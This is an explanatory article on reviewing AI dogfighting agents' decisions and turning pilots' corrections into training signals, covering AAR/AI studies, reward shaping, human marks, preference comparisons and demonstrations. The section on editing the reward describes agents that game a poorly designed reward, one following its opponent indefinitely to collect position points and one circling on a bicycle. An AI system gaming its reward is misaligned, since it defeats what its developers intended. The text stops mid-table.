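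Choosing which moment of a fight to review takes skill. According to The JAG Reporter's *Fighter Feedback*, junior pilots start by identifying a handful of valid errors, while experienced weapons officers learn to find the split-second decisions that determine whether a pilot wins or dies. These are critical moments, points where a choice strongly affects the outcome.

People also have to admit their mistakes. Laughlin Air Force Base's *The Art of the Debrief* says that rank doesn't count in a debrief, so a junior airman can tell a colonel that he got something wrong. *The Fighter Pilot Debrief* (2026) explains that after accidents, the Air Force uses a rule called safety privilege so that those involved can speak openly to investigators. An agent needs no such protection, because software can log everything it receives and does. But a reviewer who could ask a human pilot what he saw and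 what he was trying to do has to get those answers from an explanation when the pilot is an agent.

The answers matter even when the action was clearly wrong. *Improving pilots' tactical decisions in air combat training* (2024) warns that if a debrief lacks depth and breadth, instructors may give incomplete or false feedback on what a trainee understood, which may leave the trainee worse off. If the pilot above had misjudged a speed, an instructor who told him to be less aggressive would be correcting the wrong fault.

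### How much debriefs help people

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, combined results from 46 samples with 2,136 participants. They measured the benefit of debriefs with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores. The average *d* was 0.67, which they describe as a 25% improvement.

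That percentage appears to be converted from *d* and doesn't mean that scores were 25% higher. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.67 means that the average person who debriefed did better than about 75% of those who didn't, compared with 50% if debriefs had no effect. Leaving out three unusually large results lowers *d* to 0.54 and the 75% to about 71%. Many of the studies didn't assign people to debriefs at random, so some of the difference may reflect who took part.

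*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) is larger, covering 61 studies, and finds a *d* of 0.79 on a wider range of training measures. Highly structured reviews worked better than less structured ones in the military, but not in healthcare.

The two analyses disagree about what makes a debrief work. In the earlier one, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found that video and similar aids made almost no difference, while Keiser and Arthur found that objective recordings consistently helped. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also found that debriefs with a facilitator had three times the effect of those without, but few of their studies lacked a facilitator. Keiser and Arthur report that some of the most effective combinations were reviews that participants led themselves. The disagreement about facilitators matters to anyone planning to review many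 of an agent's fights, because a facilitator for each one would be expensive.

Both figures measure how much people improve after discussing their own performance, so neither measures how well a review of an AI agent would work. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli don't count it as a debrief if a coach simply tells someone how to improve. A pilot who reviews an agent's fight learns something, but the agent stays the same until somebody retrains it. The first question is whether the pilot finds the agent's real faults.

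### After-Action Review for AI

Researchers at Oregon State University adapted the Army's method for this purpose and named it After-Action Review for AI, or AAR/AI. Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"*, intended it for people who know a field well and must decide whether, and in what circumstances, to rely on an agent. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, set out its seven steps:

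1. A facilitator explains the rules of the review and the situation.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objectives.
3. The reviewer says what should happen next.
4. The reviewer watches the replay and describes what did happen.
5. The reviewer works out why it happened.
6. The reviewer decides whether to let the agent make such decisions, and what should change.
7. After the last decision, the reviewer draws general lessons.

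The reviewer repeats steps 3 to 6, the inner loop, for each decision or short run of decisions. In the first study, participants also noted anything good, bad or interesting on an index card so they didn't have to rely on memory.

Reviewers commit to a prediction before they see what the agent did, and they give their own reason before they read the agent's explanation. Without the prediction, they could easily judge a decision by how the fight turned out. A reviewer who reads the explanation first may just repeat it.

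In the Army's after-action review, the commander's plan defines what was supposed to happen. An agent trained by reinforcement learning has no such plan, so AAR/AI, which adapts the Army's review for AI, uses the reviewer's own expectation, which may be wrong.

### One dogfight, step by step

In this invented example, a pilot reviews a fight flown by the agent from the earlier table of rewards. The agent gets behind its opponent, overshoots at 70 seconds and loses at 110. The pilot uses a display that splits the value of each action into aim, position and distance.

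In steps 1 and 2, the facilitator explains that the fight is one-on-one with guns only, and asks the pilot to judge when the agent would be a reliable wingman. The agent earns reward for aiming at its opponent, staying behind it and keeping within gun range.

**Step 3.** The replay stops at 60 seconds. The agent is 2,500 feet behind its opponent and closing at 250 feet per second, so it will draw level in ten seconds. The pilot writes that the agent should fly a high yo-yo, climbing to lose speed.

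In step 4, the replay runs for three seconds, and the agent keeps its nose on the opponent without slowing down. The pilot writes down exactly what the agent did.

**Step 5.** The pilot guesses that the agent wanted the shot so badly that it didn't care about overshooting. Then the display opens:

| Part of the value | Press on | High yo-yo |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | 5 | 2 |
| Position behind the opponent | 3 | 5 |
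| Distance | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 8 |

The guess is only half right. Aim was the deciding factor, but the agent also took position into account. It wrongly predicted a position worth 3 if it pressed on, when it was about to fly out in front of its opponent. As the pilot moves the replay forward, the expected value of the position stays near 3 until 69 seconds, then drops below zero.

**Step 6.** The pilot would not let the agent handle fast approaches. The display suggests giving the agent more practice at approaching too fast, so that it learns the consequences. If the first guess had been right, the obvious remedy would have been a bigger reward for position.

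The loop then starts again at 88 seconds, just before the agent's hard turn. The pilot expects this turn, so there is nothing to correct.

**Step 7.** The pilot concludes that the agent holds its position well when it closes slowly and loses it when it closes fast. So far this is a hypothesis based on one fight.

Unlike in a human debrief, developers using a simulator can restart the fight at 60 seconds a few hundred times, with slightly different starting positions, and make the agent press on in half of the runs and climb in the other half. If pressing on wins more often, the pilot has mistaken bad luck for a bad decision. This guards against hindsight better than a written prediction, which only records what the pilot believed beforehand.

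### Whether the procedure finds more faults

In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) compared people who used the AAR/AI procedure with people who didn't. Each of the 65 participants had played at least ten hours of strategy games and had never taken an AI class. The researchers assigned them by coin toss, 33 to the AAR/AI group and 32 to the other.

Participants watched an agent play a custom version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Two AI players fight along two lanes, and each has a base at its end of each lane. At up to 40 decision points, each player can buy buildings that produce three types of troops, which beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors. A player wins by destroying either enemy base. The agent chooses its purchases by looking two steps ahead, using three neural networks. One ranks the options, another predicts how the game will look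 after each, and the third estimates the chance of winning from there. The explanation showed part of this reasoning as a branching diagram.

In this study, a fault was a mistake in the agent's reasoning that the diagram revealed, not merely a losing move. For example, the agent once predicted 21 of its own marines in a lane where it had buildings for only four, and once predicted that a damaged base would recover, which the game doesn't allow. There were ten faults, five in the predictions and five in the estimates of who would win. All had occurred naturally, but the researchers exaggerated nine of them because people in early trials had rarely noticed the subtle ones.

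Everyone had 30 to 40 minutes of training, then spent 10 to 40 minutes examining each of the same two decisions. Both groups predicted the agent's move, watched it, said what the agent had done and marked problems in the diagram. The AAR/AI group also had to say why the agent acted as it did and what they would change, and they answered similar questions about every problem they reported. They could label each problem, and they had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another.

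Participants could earn one point for locating a fault and one for describing it, with half a point for a partial description. The researchers calculated two scores for each person:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{points}}{2\times 10}\qquad\text{precision}=\frac{\text{points}}{2\times\text{reports}}$$

Recall measures how many of the faults the person found, and precision measures how many of the person's reports were right. Someone who files 12 reports and earns 5 points has a recall of 25% and a precision of about 21%. Finding the same fault twice earns no extra points.

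| Average per person | With AAR/AI | Without AAR/AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Precision | 17.9% | 11.6% |

The AAR/AI group did better on all ten faults, including one that nobody in the other group found. Its precision was also higher, whereas raising recall by reporting everything would normally lower precision. The evidence for the difference in precision is much weaker than for recall (*p* = 0.046 against *p* < 0.0001). Khanna and colleagues also write that AAR/AI participants were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but that figure is an odds ratio, which can be much larger than the ratio of the probabilities. The AAR/AI group's recall was about three times as high as the other group's.

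Both groups had the same explanations, so this is evidence for the review procedure and can't show whether explanations help people find faults. It also doesn't test the prediction step, which both groups carried out. The extra questions, the labels and the fixed order were only tested together. The AAR/AI group also spent significantly more time on both decisions, so some of the benefit may have come from looking longer. A fairer comparison would make the other group spend the same time on the diagram.

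Even with the procedure, people missed more than three-quarters of the ten faults, and most of their reports matched none of them. Some of those reports may have described real weaknesses that weren't on the researchers' list. Still, if a developer made a correction for every report, most of the corrections would be for unconfirmed faults.

An earlier experiment by Dodge and colleagues offers a little evidence on explanations themselves. In it, 22 students used AAR/AI with one of two diagrams. The simpler diagram showed only the agent's options and their values, while the fuller one also showed what the agent predicted would happen next. Students with the fuller diagram made 48 comments that drew on the explanation and reported nine problems, and some caught predictions that turned out to be false. Students with the simpler diagram made 20 such comments and reported four problems, all of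 them disagreements with the agent's strategy, such as questioning why it hadn't spent all its money. The groups were too small for a statistical comparison, but the difference makes sense, because students could check predictions against what happened next in the game, which they couldn't do with values alone.

This is a problem for air combat because an agent like Lockheed Martin's chooses its control inputs directly from the current situation, without predicting a future that a pilot could check. Its critic estimates future reward, and a pilot can look for contradictions in those estimates, as Saldiran's group did with mirror-image fights. But an estimate such as "the position is worth 3" is harder to refute than a concrete prediction such as "you will have 21 marines".

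### Choosing what to review

Khanna and colleagues chose the two decisions in advance because they contained faults, but a pilot reviewing a new recording has to find the faulty decisions unaided. A full five-minute round can contain 15,000 decisions, and reviewing them all at the study's minimum of ten minutes each would take 2,500 hours.

Some reviewers tire of the questions well before that. Participants in the first AAR/AI study reviewed every third decision of one game in about 50 minutes, and some found the process repetitive. In the later experiment, the AAR/AI group didn't report a significantly heavier workload, though 14 of the 65 participants didn't fill in the workload questionnaire. Neither study tested whether people miss more faults late in a long session. Dodge and colleagues suggest letting reviewers decide where to pause.

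In *Why did my AI agent lose?*, Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues extended AAR/AI to long games. The reviewer now works at three levels. At the episode level, they use charts of the whole game to pick decisions to examine more closely. At the decision level, they predict and describe what the agent did, as before. At the explanation level, they open the diagram for that decision and look for the reason the agent made it.

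They illustrate this with a fictional reviewer, Jane, and a game that their agent lost. Jane sees one base's health start to collapse at decision point 13 and works backward. At point 11, the enemy had bought nine marines for that lane, but the agent had predicted a single unit of another type. Jane expects the agent to defend the lane at point 12, but it buys troops for the other lane. The diagram shows that the agent gave most of its options a 98% to 99% chance of winning, so it seems to have underestimated the threat. She recommends more training on similar situations.

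One of Jane's charts shows the agent's estimates of its chance of winning, which stayed high for most of the game and began to swing wildly only at point 13, after the bad decision. A reviewer who used that chart alone to choose where to look would have started too late. The estimates are themselves under review, so they are a poor guide to where the agent made mistakes.

The same difficulty affects the options a reviewer can compare. In the first study, the diagram showed the four actions the agent rated highest. One participant complained that these weren't the best four, and another wanted to see what the agent considered its worst choice. Khanna and colleagues later showed the top two, a middle one and the bottom two, but all five came from the 20 the agent had already shortlisted. If the agent ranks the right move too low to make the shortlist, the diagram won't show it.

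Starting a review from a loss makes people search harder, but it also makes hindsight bias more likely because they already know the outcome. Jane knows how the game ended, and Khanna's participants knew from the start that the agent would lose. Starting from losses also means that nobody examines the wins. A squadron that reviewed only lost fights would never have looked at "Dive and Chase". A sensible sample would include some wins and some moments picked at random.

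### Talking to the replay

Gu and colleagues, at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, replaced the forms with a conversation. In their test setting, a person and an AI agent have 15 minutes to build a house together in the video game Minecraft. Afterwards, the person watches two synchronized videos, one from each player's point of view, and types questions to the language model GPT-4. The researchers call this an after-action explanation.

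With each question, the language model receives a description of the mission and the agent's decision-making, a log of events and the current time in the replay, but not the videos. In the researchers' example, the agent keeps chopping wood although its partner already has enough for the whole house. The person asks which phase of its plan the agent was in and learns how to work with it better next time.

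The answer can be accurate because one of their agents follows a decision tree, and the log records which branch it took. A neural network agent's log would contain only positions, speeds and control settings, so the language model would have to infer the agent's reasons from the flight path. A better language model would make better guesses, but it couldn't recover a reason that the log doesn't contain.

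Marks on the timeline show where the agent's behavior changed, so the reviewer can jump to those moments. This saves time, but the reviewer can miss a failure to act. In the invented dogfight, the agent's mistake at 60 seconds was to carry on as before, so the timeline would have no mark there.

Gu and colleagues have described a user study but have not reported results. Participants would build a house three times, with or without the review tool in between. The researchers could add random errors to the agent's perception, decisions or actions, then see whether people could tell why it was behaving strangely. That would be a good test because the researchers would know the right answer.

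### Confidence without accuracy

People can come away from an explanation more certain than it justifies. In the first AAR/AI study, several participants seemed sure of the agent's long-term plan, and one felt "certain" that it was trying to destroy a particular base. But the diagram showed no such plan, and the agent looked only two steps ahead. Dodge and colleagues found this troubling, although they didn't measure how often it happened or whether it led to worse judgments. The participants were following the AAR/AI procedure at the time, so its questions don't prevent this overconfidence. Asking "why" may even encourage it, because people feel they have to supply a reason.

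Fluent explanations could make this worse. Gu and colleagues cite one experiment in which people preferred a language model's explanations of a robot to explanations generated from fixed rules. In another, people found such explanations clear even though the explanations weren't consistently accurate. A chat also lets reviewers keep asking until they get an answer that fits what they already believe.

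It would help if reviewers recorded how sure they are of each fault before the developers test it in the simulator. If the faults they call certain turn out to be real no more often than the ones they call possible, a squadron should ignore the reviewers' confidence when it decides what to retrain.

### What pilots might do differently

None of these participants was reviewing a dogfight, and ten hours of gaming is far less than the 2,000 hours "Banger" had in the F-16. A pilot would probably notice more. In the first AAR/AI study, two participants with strategy-game experience were particularly critical of the agent's decisions, while those with less experience seemed more accepting.

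Experience could also mislead a pilot. Heron's agent beat Banger mostly with close, head-on gunfire, which Air Force training rules restrict. Many pilots would have said in step 3 that the agent should keep its distance and turn next. In step 6 they would have listed its best tactic as a fault, and they might be right if the agent has to fly near people.

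## How a pilot's correction becomes a training signal

Suppose the pilot in the invented review is right that the agent should have flown a high yo-yo at 60 seconds. Developers have five common ways to turn that correction into a training signal, and each requires something different from the pilot.

| Method | What the pilot provides | What changes in training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward edit | An opinion on which positions or actions are good | The reward, which a developer rewrites |
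| New practice | A situation that the agent handles badly | Starting positions and opponents |
| Marks | "Good" or "bad" for single actions | A prediction of the pilot's approval, which helps to choose actions |
| Comparison | A choice between two recorded flights | A reward learned from many such choices |
| Demonstration | A flight that shows the right maneuver | Actions to copy, or a path to follow |

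Marks, comparisons and demonstrations, in their basic form, make no use of the pilot's reasons.

### Editing the reward

The obvious response to an overshoot is to reward the agent for staying behind its opponent. Suppose a win is worth 50 points and nothing else counts, and a developer adds 1 point for every second spent behind the opponent. At 70 seconds into a five-minute round, the agent is behind its opponent and has a clear shot. Rewards lose 1% of their weight for each second of delay. If the agent shoots the opponent down now, it gets 50 points. If it follows the opponent for the remaining 230 seconds and draws, it gets

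$$1+0.99+0.99^2+\dots+0.99^{229}\approx 90$$

Training therefore favors following. The agent would score even higher by following for most of that time and shooting at the very end, but the state usually doesn't include the time remaining, so the agent has no way to time the shot. It learns to keep collecting position points without ever finishing the fight.

Similarly, an agent learning to ride a bicycle in 1998 rode in circles around its starting point because its developers, Randløv and Alstrøm, rewarded it for riding toward a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. Klassen (2016) quotes them in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides.

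Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this problem. The developer first gives every situation *s* a score, Φ(*s*), called its potential. When the agent moves from situation *s* to situation *s*′, it receives the bonus

$$F=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The agent gains points when its position improves and loses them when it gets worse. If being behind the opponent has a potential of 20 and every other position has 0, the agent gains 0.99 × 20 = 19.8 points for getting behind and loses 20 for leaving. It also loses 0.2 points for each second it stays there, so it can't gain points overall by waiting or by moving in and out.

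To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, add up the discounted bonuses over a round of *T* steps:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)]+\gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)]+\dots=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels out. If the developer sets the potential to zero once the round is over, the total is −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on the starting position. Every policy's score shifts by the same amount, so the best one stays the best. Here are the agent's two options at 70 seconds under each reward:

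| Option | Reward for winning only | With 1 point per second behind | With potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot now | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Follow and draw | 0 | 90 | −20 |

With the potential-based bonus, shooting still leads by 50 points, as before the edit. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change to the reward, except rescaling all of it, can make a worse policy look best unless the developer knows more about the task.

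Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the true value of each situation, meaning the reward still to come if the agent plays as well as possible. A developer should therefore ask the pilot how good a position is, which pilots judge all the time, rather than how many points it deserves per second. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, adding a bonus based on the potential Φ is equivalent to starting training with Φ as the agent's first estimate of each situation's value, at least for simple agents that keep their values in a table. A poor estimate from the pilot may slow learning, but it doesn't change the best policy.

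The guarantee that the best policy stays the same is also a limitation. If a squadron wants the agent to stay 500 feet from other aircraft even when a closer pass would win, the best policy has to change, so the rule needs a real penalty. The guarantee also applies only to the best possible policy, and an agent that has flown 20,000 rounds may still be far from it.

Some air combat reward functions score the agent's position directly. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques for Noisy Air Combat Environment* (2023), the agent gets up to 1 point per step for pointing at its opponent from behind, and nothing extra for a kill. This fits the paper's stated aim of air combat, which is to get behind the opponent and follow it for as long as possible, but it gives the agent no reason to end the fight. The reward in *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for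 Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) encourages the agent to get close to its opponent quickly. This could make ramming attractive, so the agent gets the success bonus only if its missile hits.

Lockheed Martin's developers edited their reward to discourage overshooting, the fault in the invented fight. For the second version of their maneuvering specialist, they added a penalty for getting too close to the opponent. Pope and colleagues report that the full agent's wins minus losses over 300 test rounds rose only from 52 to 56. But the new specialist also made 50 decisions a second instead of 10 and had trained for just a week, so it's impossible to tell what the penalty alone achieved. A specialist can take a month to train, so edits like this are slow to test.

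### Changing the practice

In the invented review, the remedy for the overshoot was more practice at fast approaches. Developers could provide this by starting some training rounds from the position at 60 seconds. The agent would then learn from its own results whether the high yo-yo works, so training could also reveal a mistake in the pilot's correction.

Pope and colleagues made similar adjustments. They biased a quarter of the specialists' starting positions toward low altitude. If an opponent often forced the agent below the minimum altitude, they took this to mean the agent needed better low-altitude tactics. They also randomly varied some starting positions to keep the agent from overfitting to a fixed set.

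Variation in training matters because an agent may not transfer a skill to conditions it hasn't practiced in. In *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Cilan, Demir and colleagues at Turkish Aerospace trained agents to fly aerobatics, usually starting from 4,000 feet. Without further training, the agents could fly a loop from other altitudes, probably because a loop passes through many altitudes, but their barrel rolls became distorted. If a pilot reports one bad approach, developers should therefore train the agent on a range of approaches with different speeds, heights and angles.

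This method takes little of the pilot's time, but it works only if the reward already favors the right behavior. Otherwise, more practice would only make an agent better at collecting position points.

### Marking actions good or bad

A pilot can also watch the agent and mark its actions as good (+1) or bad (−1). The standard method for using these marks is TAMER, which *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) describes and extends. A model *H*(*s*, *a*) learns to predict the mark the person would give action *a* in state *s*, and the agent picks the action with the highest prediction. TAMER ignores the ordinary reward, so the agent depends entirely on the person's judgment.

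DQN-TAMER combines the two. It picks the action with the highest value of

$$\alpha_q\,Q(s,a)+\alpha_h\,H(s,a)$$

where *Q* is the usual estimate of future reward, and the weights α determine how much each part counts. In the invented review, the agent valued pressing on at 9 and the yo-yo at 8. Suppose the pilot marks pressing on as bad and the yo-yo as good, and both weights are 1. Pressing on now scores 9 − 1 = 8 and the yo-yo scores 8 + 1 = 9, so the agent flies the yo-yo.

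The weight on human marks then shrinks toward zero as training continues. Once it falls below one half, the agent returns to pressing on unless its own experience has changed the values. The agent therefore tries the yo-yo for a while because of the marks, but continues only if the results are good enough. This protects the agent from a pilot's mistakes, but the weight must not shrink too fast. Arakawa and colleagues multiplied it by 0.9999 at every step, which halves it after about 6,900 steps. An agent making 50 decisions a second in a dogfight would reach that point in less than two and a half minutes of flight.

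Arakawa and colleagues tested these methods with imperfect feedback in a small maze and a simple taxi game. Programs stood in for people and marked each move by whether it brought the agent closer to its goal. Some marks arrived a step or two late, and others never arrived. Adding the marks to the reward helped the agent learn faster when they were immediate, but not when they were delayed. When the marks stopped after 30 rounds, the agent that used TAMER alone stopped improving, while the one that used DQN-TAMER continued to improve. In a demonstration with a robot car, software converted a real person's facial expressions into marks. It got about 15% of them wrong, but the car still learned to get through a maze.

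The simulated observers criticized every step away from the goal as readily as they praised every step toward it, so an agent that moved back and forth gained nothing overall. Many people would be less even-handed. If a person praised progress but ignored retreats, and developers simply added those marks to the reward, the agent would learn to go in circles, as the bicycle did.

Delayed feedback would be a serious problem in a live dogfight, because a pilot who reacts half a second late marks a decision 25 steps after the one they meant. In a debrief, the pilot can stop the replay at the right moment, but labeling the decision at 60 seconds "bad" doesn't tell the agent what to do instead. An agent that picks from eight named maneuvers, like Han and colleagues' dogfighter, could soon try the other seven, but one that sets the stick and throttle directly has countless alternatives.

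### Comparing two flights

Pilots often recognize good flying without being able to score it or explain it fully, but they can still watch two flights and choose the better one. They don't have to demonstrate an ideal flight, which can be difficult in a complicated task. *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences* (2019) notes that the developers of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, used such preferences from experts to balance the system's competing objectives.

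To learn from these choices, a program needs a rule that connects them to rewards. Most researchers use the Bradley–Terry model. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the total rewards of flights A and B, the probability that the pilot prefers A is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{R_B-R_A}}$$

If two flights have equal totals, the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 point makes it 73%, and a lead of 3 points makes it 95%. The model allows for mistakes, which are most likely when the two flights are about equally good.

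The program starts with an estimate of the rewards. Suppose it gives 4 points to flight A, in which the agent presses on, and 3 points to flight B, in which it flies the yo-yo. It then predicts a 73% chance that the pilot will choose A and a 27% chance of B. The pilot chooses B. A simple update raises B's total and lowers A's by the prediction error, 0.73. A now has 3.27 points and B has 3.73, so the program predicts B with a probability of 61%. If the pilot had chosen A, each total would have moved by only 0.27.

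The program adjusts a model that gives a reward to each moment of a flight, then adds those rewards up to get the flight's total. It takes many comparisons to show which moments made the difference. The agent trains on the learned reward and flies new rounds for the pilot to compare.

### A reward that pilots can read

The learned reward is usually another neural network, so the pilot can't check what it has learned from the comparisons. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead used a decision tree in which each path ends in a reward rather than an action. One rule tests whether the altitude is below 50.

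To build the tree, the program gives each flight an overall score that fits the comparisons. It then splits the moments in the flights into groups, choosing the rules that most reduce the number of comparisons the tree gets wrong. Each group's reward is the average score of the flights its moments came from, weighted by how much time each flight spent in the group. Finally, the program removes rules that don't help enough to justify a bigger tree.

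Bewley and colleagues tested this on three tasks with a simulated fast jet:

- **Follow:** turn onto the path of another jet that is flying straight, and stay on it.
- **Chase:** pursue a jet that maneuvers erratically, keeping it in sight and at a set distance without flying too low.
- **Land:** make a safe approach to a runway.

Each flight lasted about 20 to 25 seconds. There was no shooting, and the other jet never reacted to the agent, so these tasks are much simpler than a dogfight.

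The flights were compared by a synthetic oracle, a program that used a reward formula the researchers had written, and no pilots took part. For Chase, the formula penalized any distance other than 20 units from the other jet, pointing the nose away from it, rolling and, above all, dropping below an altitude of 50. The learning program received only the oracle's choices, which were 1,000 error-free comparisons of 200 flights in each run. The researchers did ten runs for each task and type of reward.

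They then measured how much performance the agent lost by learning from comparisons instead of using the oracle's formula directly. On this scale, 0% means no loss and 100% means the agent did no better than one acting at random. The table shows the median of the ten runs.

| Task | Loss with neural-network reward | Loss with tree reward |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Chase | −3.0% | 4.0% |
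| Land | 1.4% | 5.0% |

The neural network was better on all three tasks, but the tree came close on two of them. A negative loss means the agent did better with the learned reward than with the formula, possibly because the learned reward gave it more useful guidance along the way.

The readable reward also let the researchers find mistakes. The best tree for Chase had 17 possible outcomes. It correctly penalized flying below 50, and the agent broke that limit in only 8 of 500 flights. But the tree had not learned the ideal distance of 20. The smallest distance in any of its rules was 43.3, so no distance rule separated a good position from one that was much too close. In a dogfight, a gap like this could teach an agent to overshoot. A pilot who read the tree could spot the gap and ask for more comparisons at short range.

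The method's performance also didn't fall much with only a quarter of the comparisons, or when the oracle made the wrong choice up to about 20% of the time. This is encouraging, but the oracle's errors were random, and its formula used only measurements that were also available to the tree. A real pilot might react to something that isn't among those 30 measurements. Bewley and colleagues leave tests with real experts to future work.

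The agent planned its actions with a model of how the aircraft moves, which it had learned from 100,000 random steps before its 200 flights. Comparing those flights with the 20,000 rounds reported from Xi'an would therefore be misleading.

### What happens with a real judge

*Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025) reports a drone experiment in which a person judged the flights. The annotator saw 1,064 pairs of simulated flight clips, skipped those that were too hard to judge and gave 1,000 usable answers. Labeling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The resulting policy flew a real 220-gram drone through continuous vertical loops.

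The annotator had also written a reward formula for the same maneuver, so the researchers could compare the annotator's choices with the formula's scores. Leaving out ties, the clip the annotator preferred scored higher only 60.7% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Merk and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the formula, which they think misses qualities such as smoothness and timing. However, the annotator could have produced the same figure by choosing inconsistently, and the clips lasted only 1.25 seconds. Showing the annotator some of the same pairs again would help separate the two explanations.

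Either explanation is a problem for anyone who edits rewards by hand. If the formula is wrong, even someone who knows the task well can write a reward that fails to capture what they want. The fault could instead lie with the judge, in which case a pilot's individual choices may be much noisier than the 20% error rate that Bewley's trees could handle.

### Preferences that don't come from pilots

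The 2026 "preference-based" dogfighting method by Zhang and colleagues calculates its preferences instead of collecting them from pilots. The program compares fights by their total discounted sparse rewards, which depend on the outcome, and ranks the fight with the higher total first. It then adjusts the weights of the dense rewards so that they agree better with those rankings.

Suppose the agent wins one fight quickly and collects 40 points for good positions and aim. In another, it follows its opponent until time runs out and collects 90. The dense reward is higher for the second fight even though the first had the better outcome, so the program should reduce the weight on position. This is a sensible automatic repair for the reward edit that led the agent to never finish a fight, and it takes no pilot time.

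Zhang and colleagues report a win rate above 50%, very few crashes and better results than the comparison methods, but these results aren't evidence about pilot feedback. A program that ranks fights by their outcome can correct a badly weighted reward, but it can't supply a pilot's knowledge. It would rank two quick wins equally even if one involved a pass too close for any pilot to accept.

### Showing the right maneuver

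The pilot can take the controls at 60 seconds and fly the yo-yo instead of judging the agent. The simplest way to use such a demonstration is behavior cloning, in which a network learns to predict the pilot's control inputs from the situation. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* describes a test with 30 simulator flights by one Brazilian Air Force pilot. The maneuver was a pop-up attack, in which the aircraft climbs from low altitude, rolls and dives at a target on the ground.

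The best network explained 97% of the variation in the pilot's inputs on recordings kept back for testing. Without information on speeds, accelerations and rates of turn, it explained 67%. These figures measure how well the network predicts a pilot's next input during the pilot's own flight. When an agent flies alone, a small error puts it in a slightly different position, where it may make a larger error, and it can end up in situations the pilot never demonstrated.

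Cilan and colleagues had a test pilot fly each maneuver once in a simulator, and recorded the aircraft's roll, heading, climb angle and speed at each moment. They then rewarded the agent for matching those values, so it could practice recovering from its own errors. The method also worked on 27 other flight paths that pilots had created.

The pilots' flights contained small wobbles, so the researchers also created clean versions of the maneuvers from their own knowledge of flying. Agents trained on these versions flew more smoothly and seemed less human. A pilot may know what a perfect loop looks like but be unable to fly one, so an agent that copies the pilot's control inputs can learn less than the pilot knows.

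### The cost in pilot hours

Pilots' time is scarce, and feedback methods use very different amounts of it. A pilot can describe a bad approach in a minute, and developers can then build thousands of practice rounds from that description. Comparing fights takes much longer. Watching 1,000 pairs of complete 110-second fights would take 61 hours, while 1,000 pairs of ten-second clips would take less than six.

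However, short clips can hide the consequences of a decision. A clip of the invented fight that stopped at 63 seconds would show the agent aiming well at its opponent but not the overshoot that followed. Clips should start before a critical moment and run until its effects are clear, so somebody has to find the critical moments first.

Demonstrations take the most effort per example because the pilot has to fly each one, so Cilan and colleagues recorded only one flight per maneuver. The Brazilian researchers supplemented their 30 flights with artificial ones generated by another network. When the models had full information about the aircraft's motion, the artificial flights made every network worse. They helped mainly when the information was incomplete and the network was a simple one that processed a single moment at a time.

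### When pilots disagree

Bewley and colleagues expect expert pilots to agree that a chase involves a trade-off between speed and smoothness, but to disagree about how much each matters. If half of a squadron clearly prefers pressing on and the other half clearly prefers the yo-yo, the Bradley–Terry model gives both flights the same reward, and the agent has no basis for choosing between them.

The model's scores also don't distinguish disagreement from uncertainty. If 70% of the choices favor the yo-yo, the model scores it about 0.85 points higher than the alternative, whether 70% of the pilots are certain it is better or every pilot finds the decision difficult. A developer should resolve disagreement by asking the squadron what it wants, and uncertainty by collecting more evidence about which maneuver works.

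Bewley and colleagues suggest learning a separate tree for each expert and comparing them. A squadron could then see, for example, that one instructor penalizes low flying much more heavily than another. None of the experiments above measured how often pilots agree. Merk and colleagues used one annotator, and the Brazilian researchers used one pilot.

### When habit becomes a limit

Errors that all pilots share are harder to detect than disagreements. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but if all the pilots learned the same habit in training, more comparisons only reinforce it in the program. A squadron trained to avoid close head-on passes would probably rate Heron's winning tactic poorly every time.

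How much the pilot's own skill and judgment limit the agent depends on the method. A cloned agent is unlikely to become better than the pilot it copies. An agent that learns from pilots' comparisons can fly better than those pilots, but only in ways they recognize as better. New practice scenarios and potential-based bonuses leave the best policy unchanged, so a pilot's mistakes mostly just slow training. DQN-TAMER has a similar effect because it gradually reduces the weight on human feedback until the agent follows the ordinary reward alone.

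Sometimes a squadron wants to limit what the agent does, for example by banning close passes near crewed aircraft. If that rule is only one part of a reward learned from 1,000 comparisons, nobody can tell how much it reduces the agent's performance or whether the agent has learned it correctly. Developers could instead write the rule as a separate penalty, train one agent with it and one without, and compare how many fights each agent loses.

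## Whether feedback teaches faster when the person gives reasons

A pilot who marks an approach as bad usually knows what was wrong with it, but a plain mark doesn't pass that on. Suppose a pilot has marked four approaches:

| Closing speed | Height | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 250 feet per second | 3,000 feet | Bad |
| 240 feet per second | 3,500 feet | Bad |
| 60 feet per second | 12,000 feet | Good |
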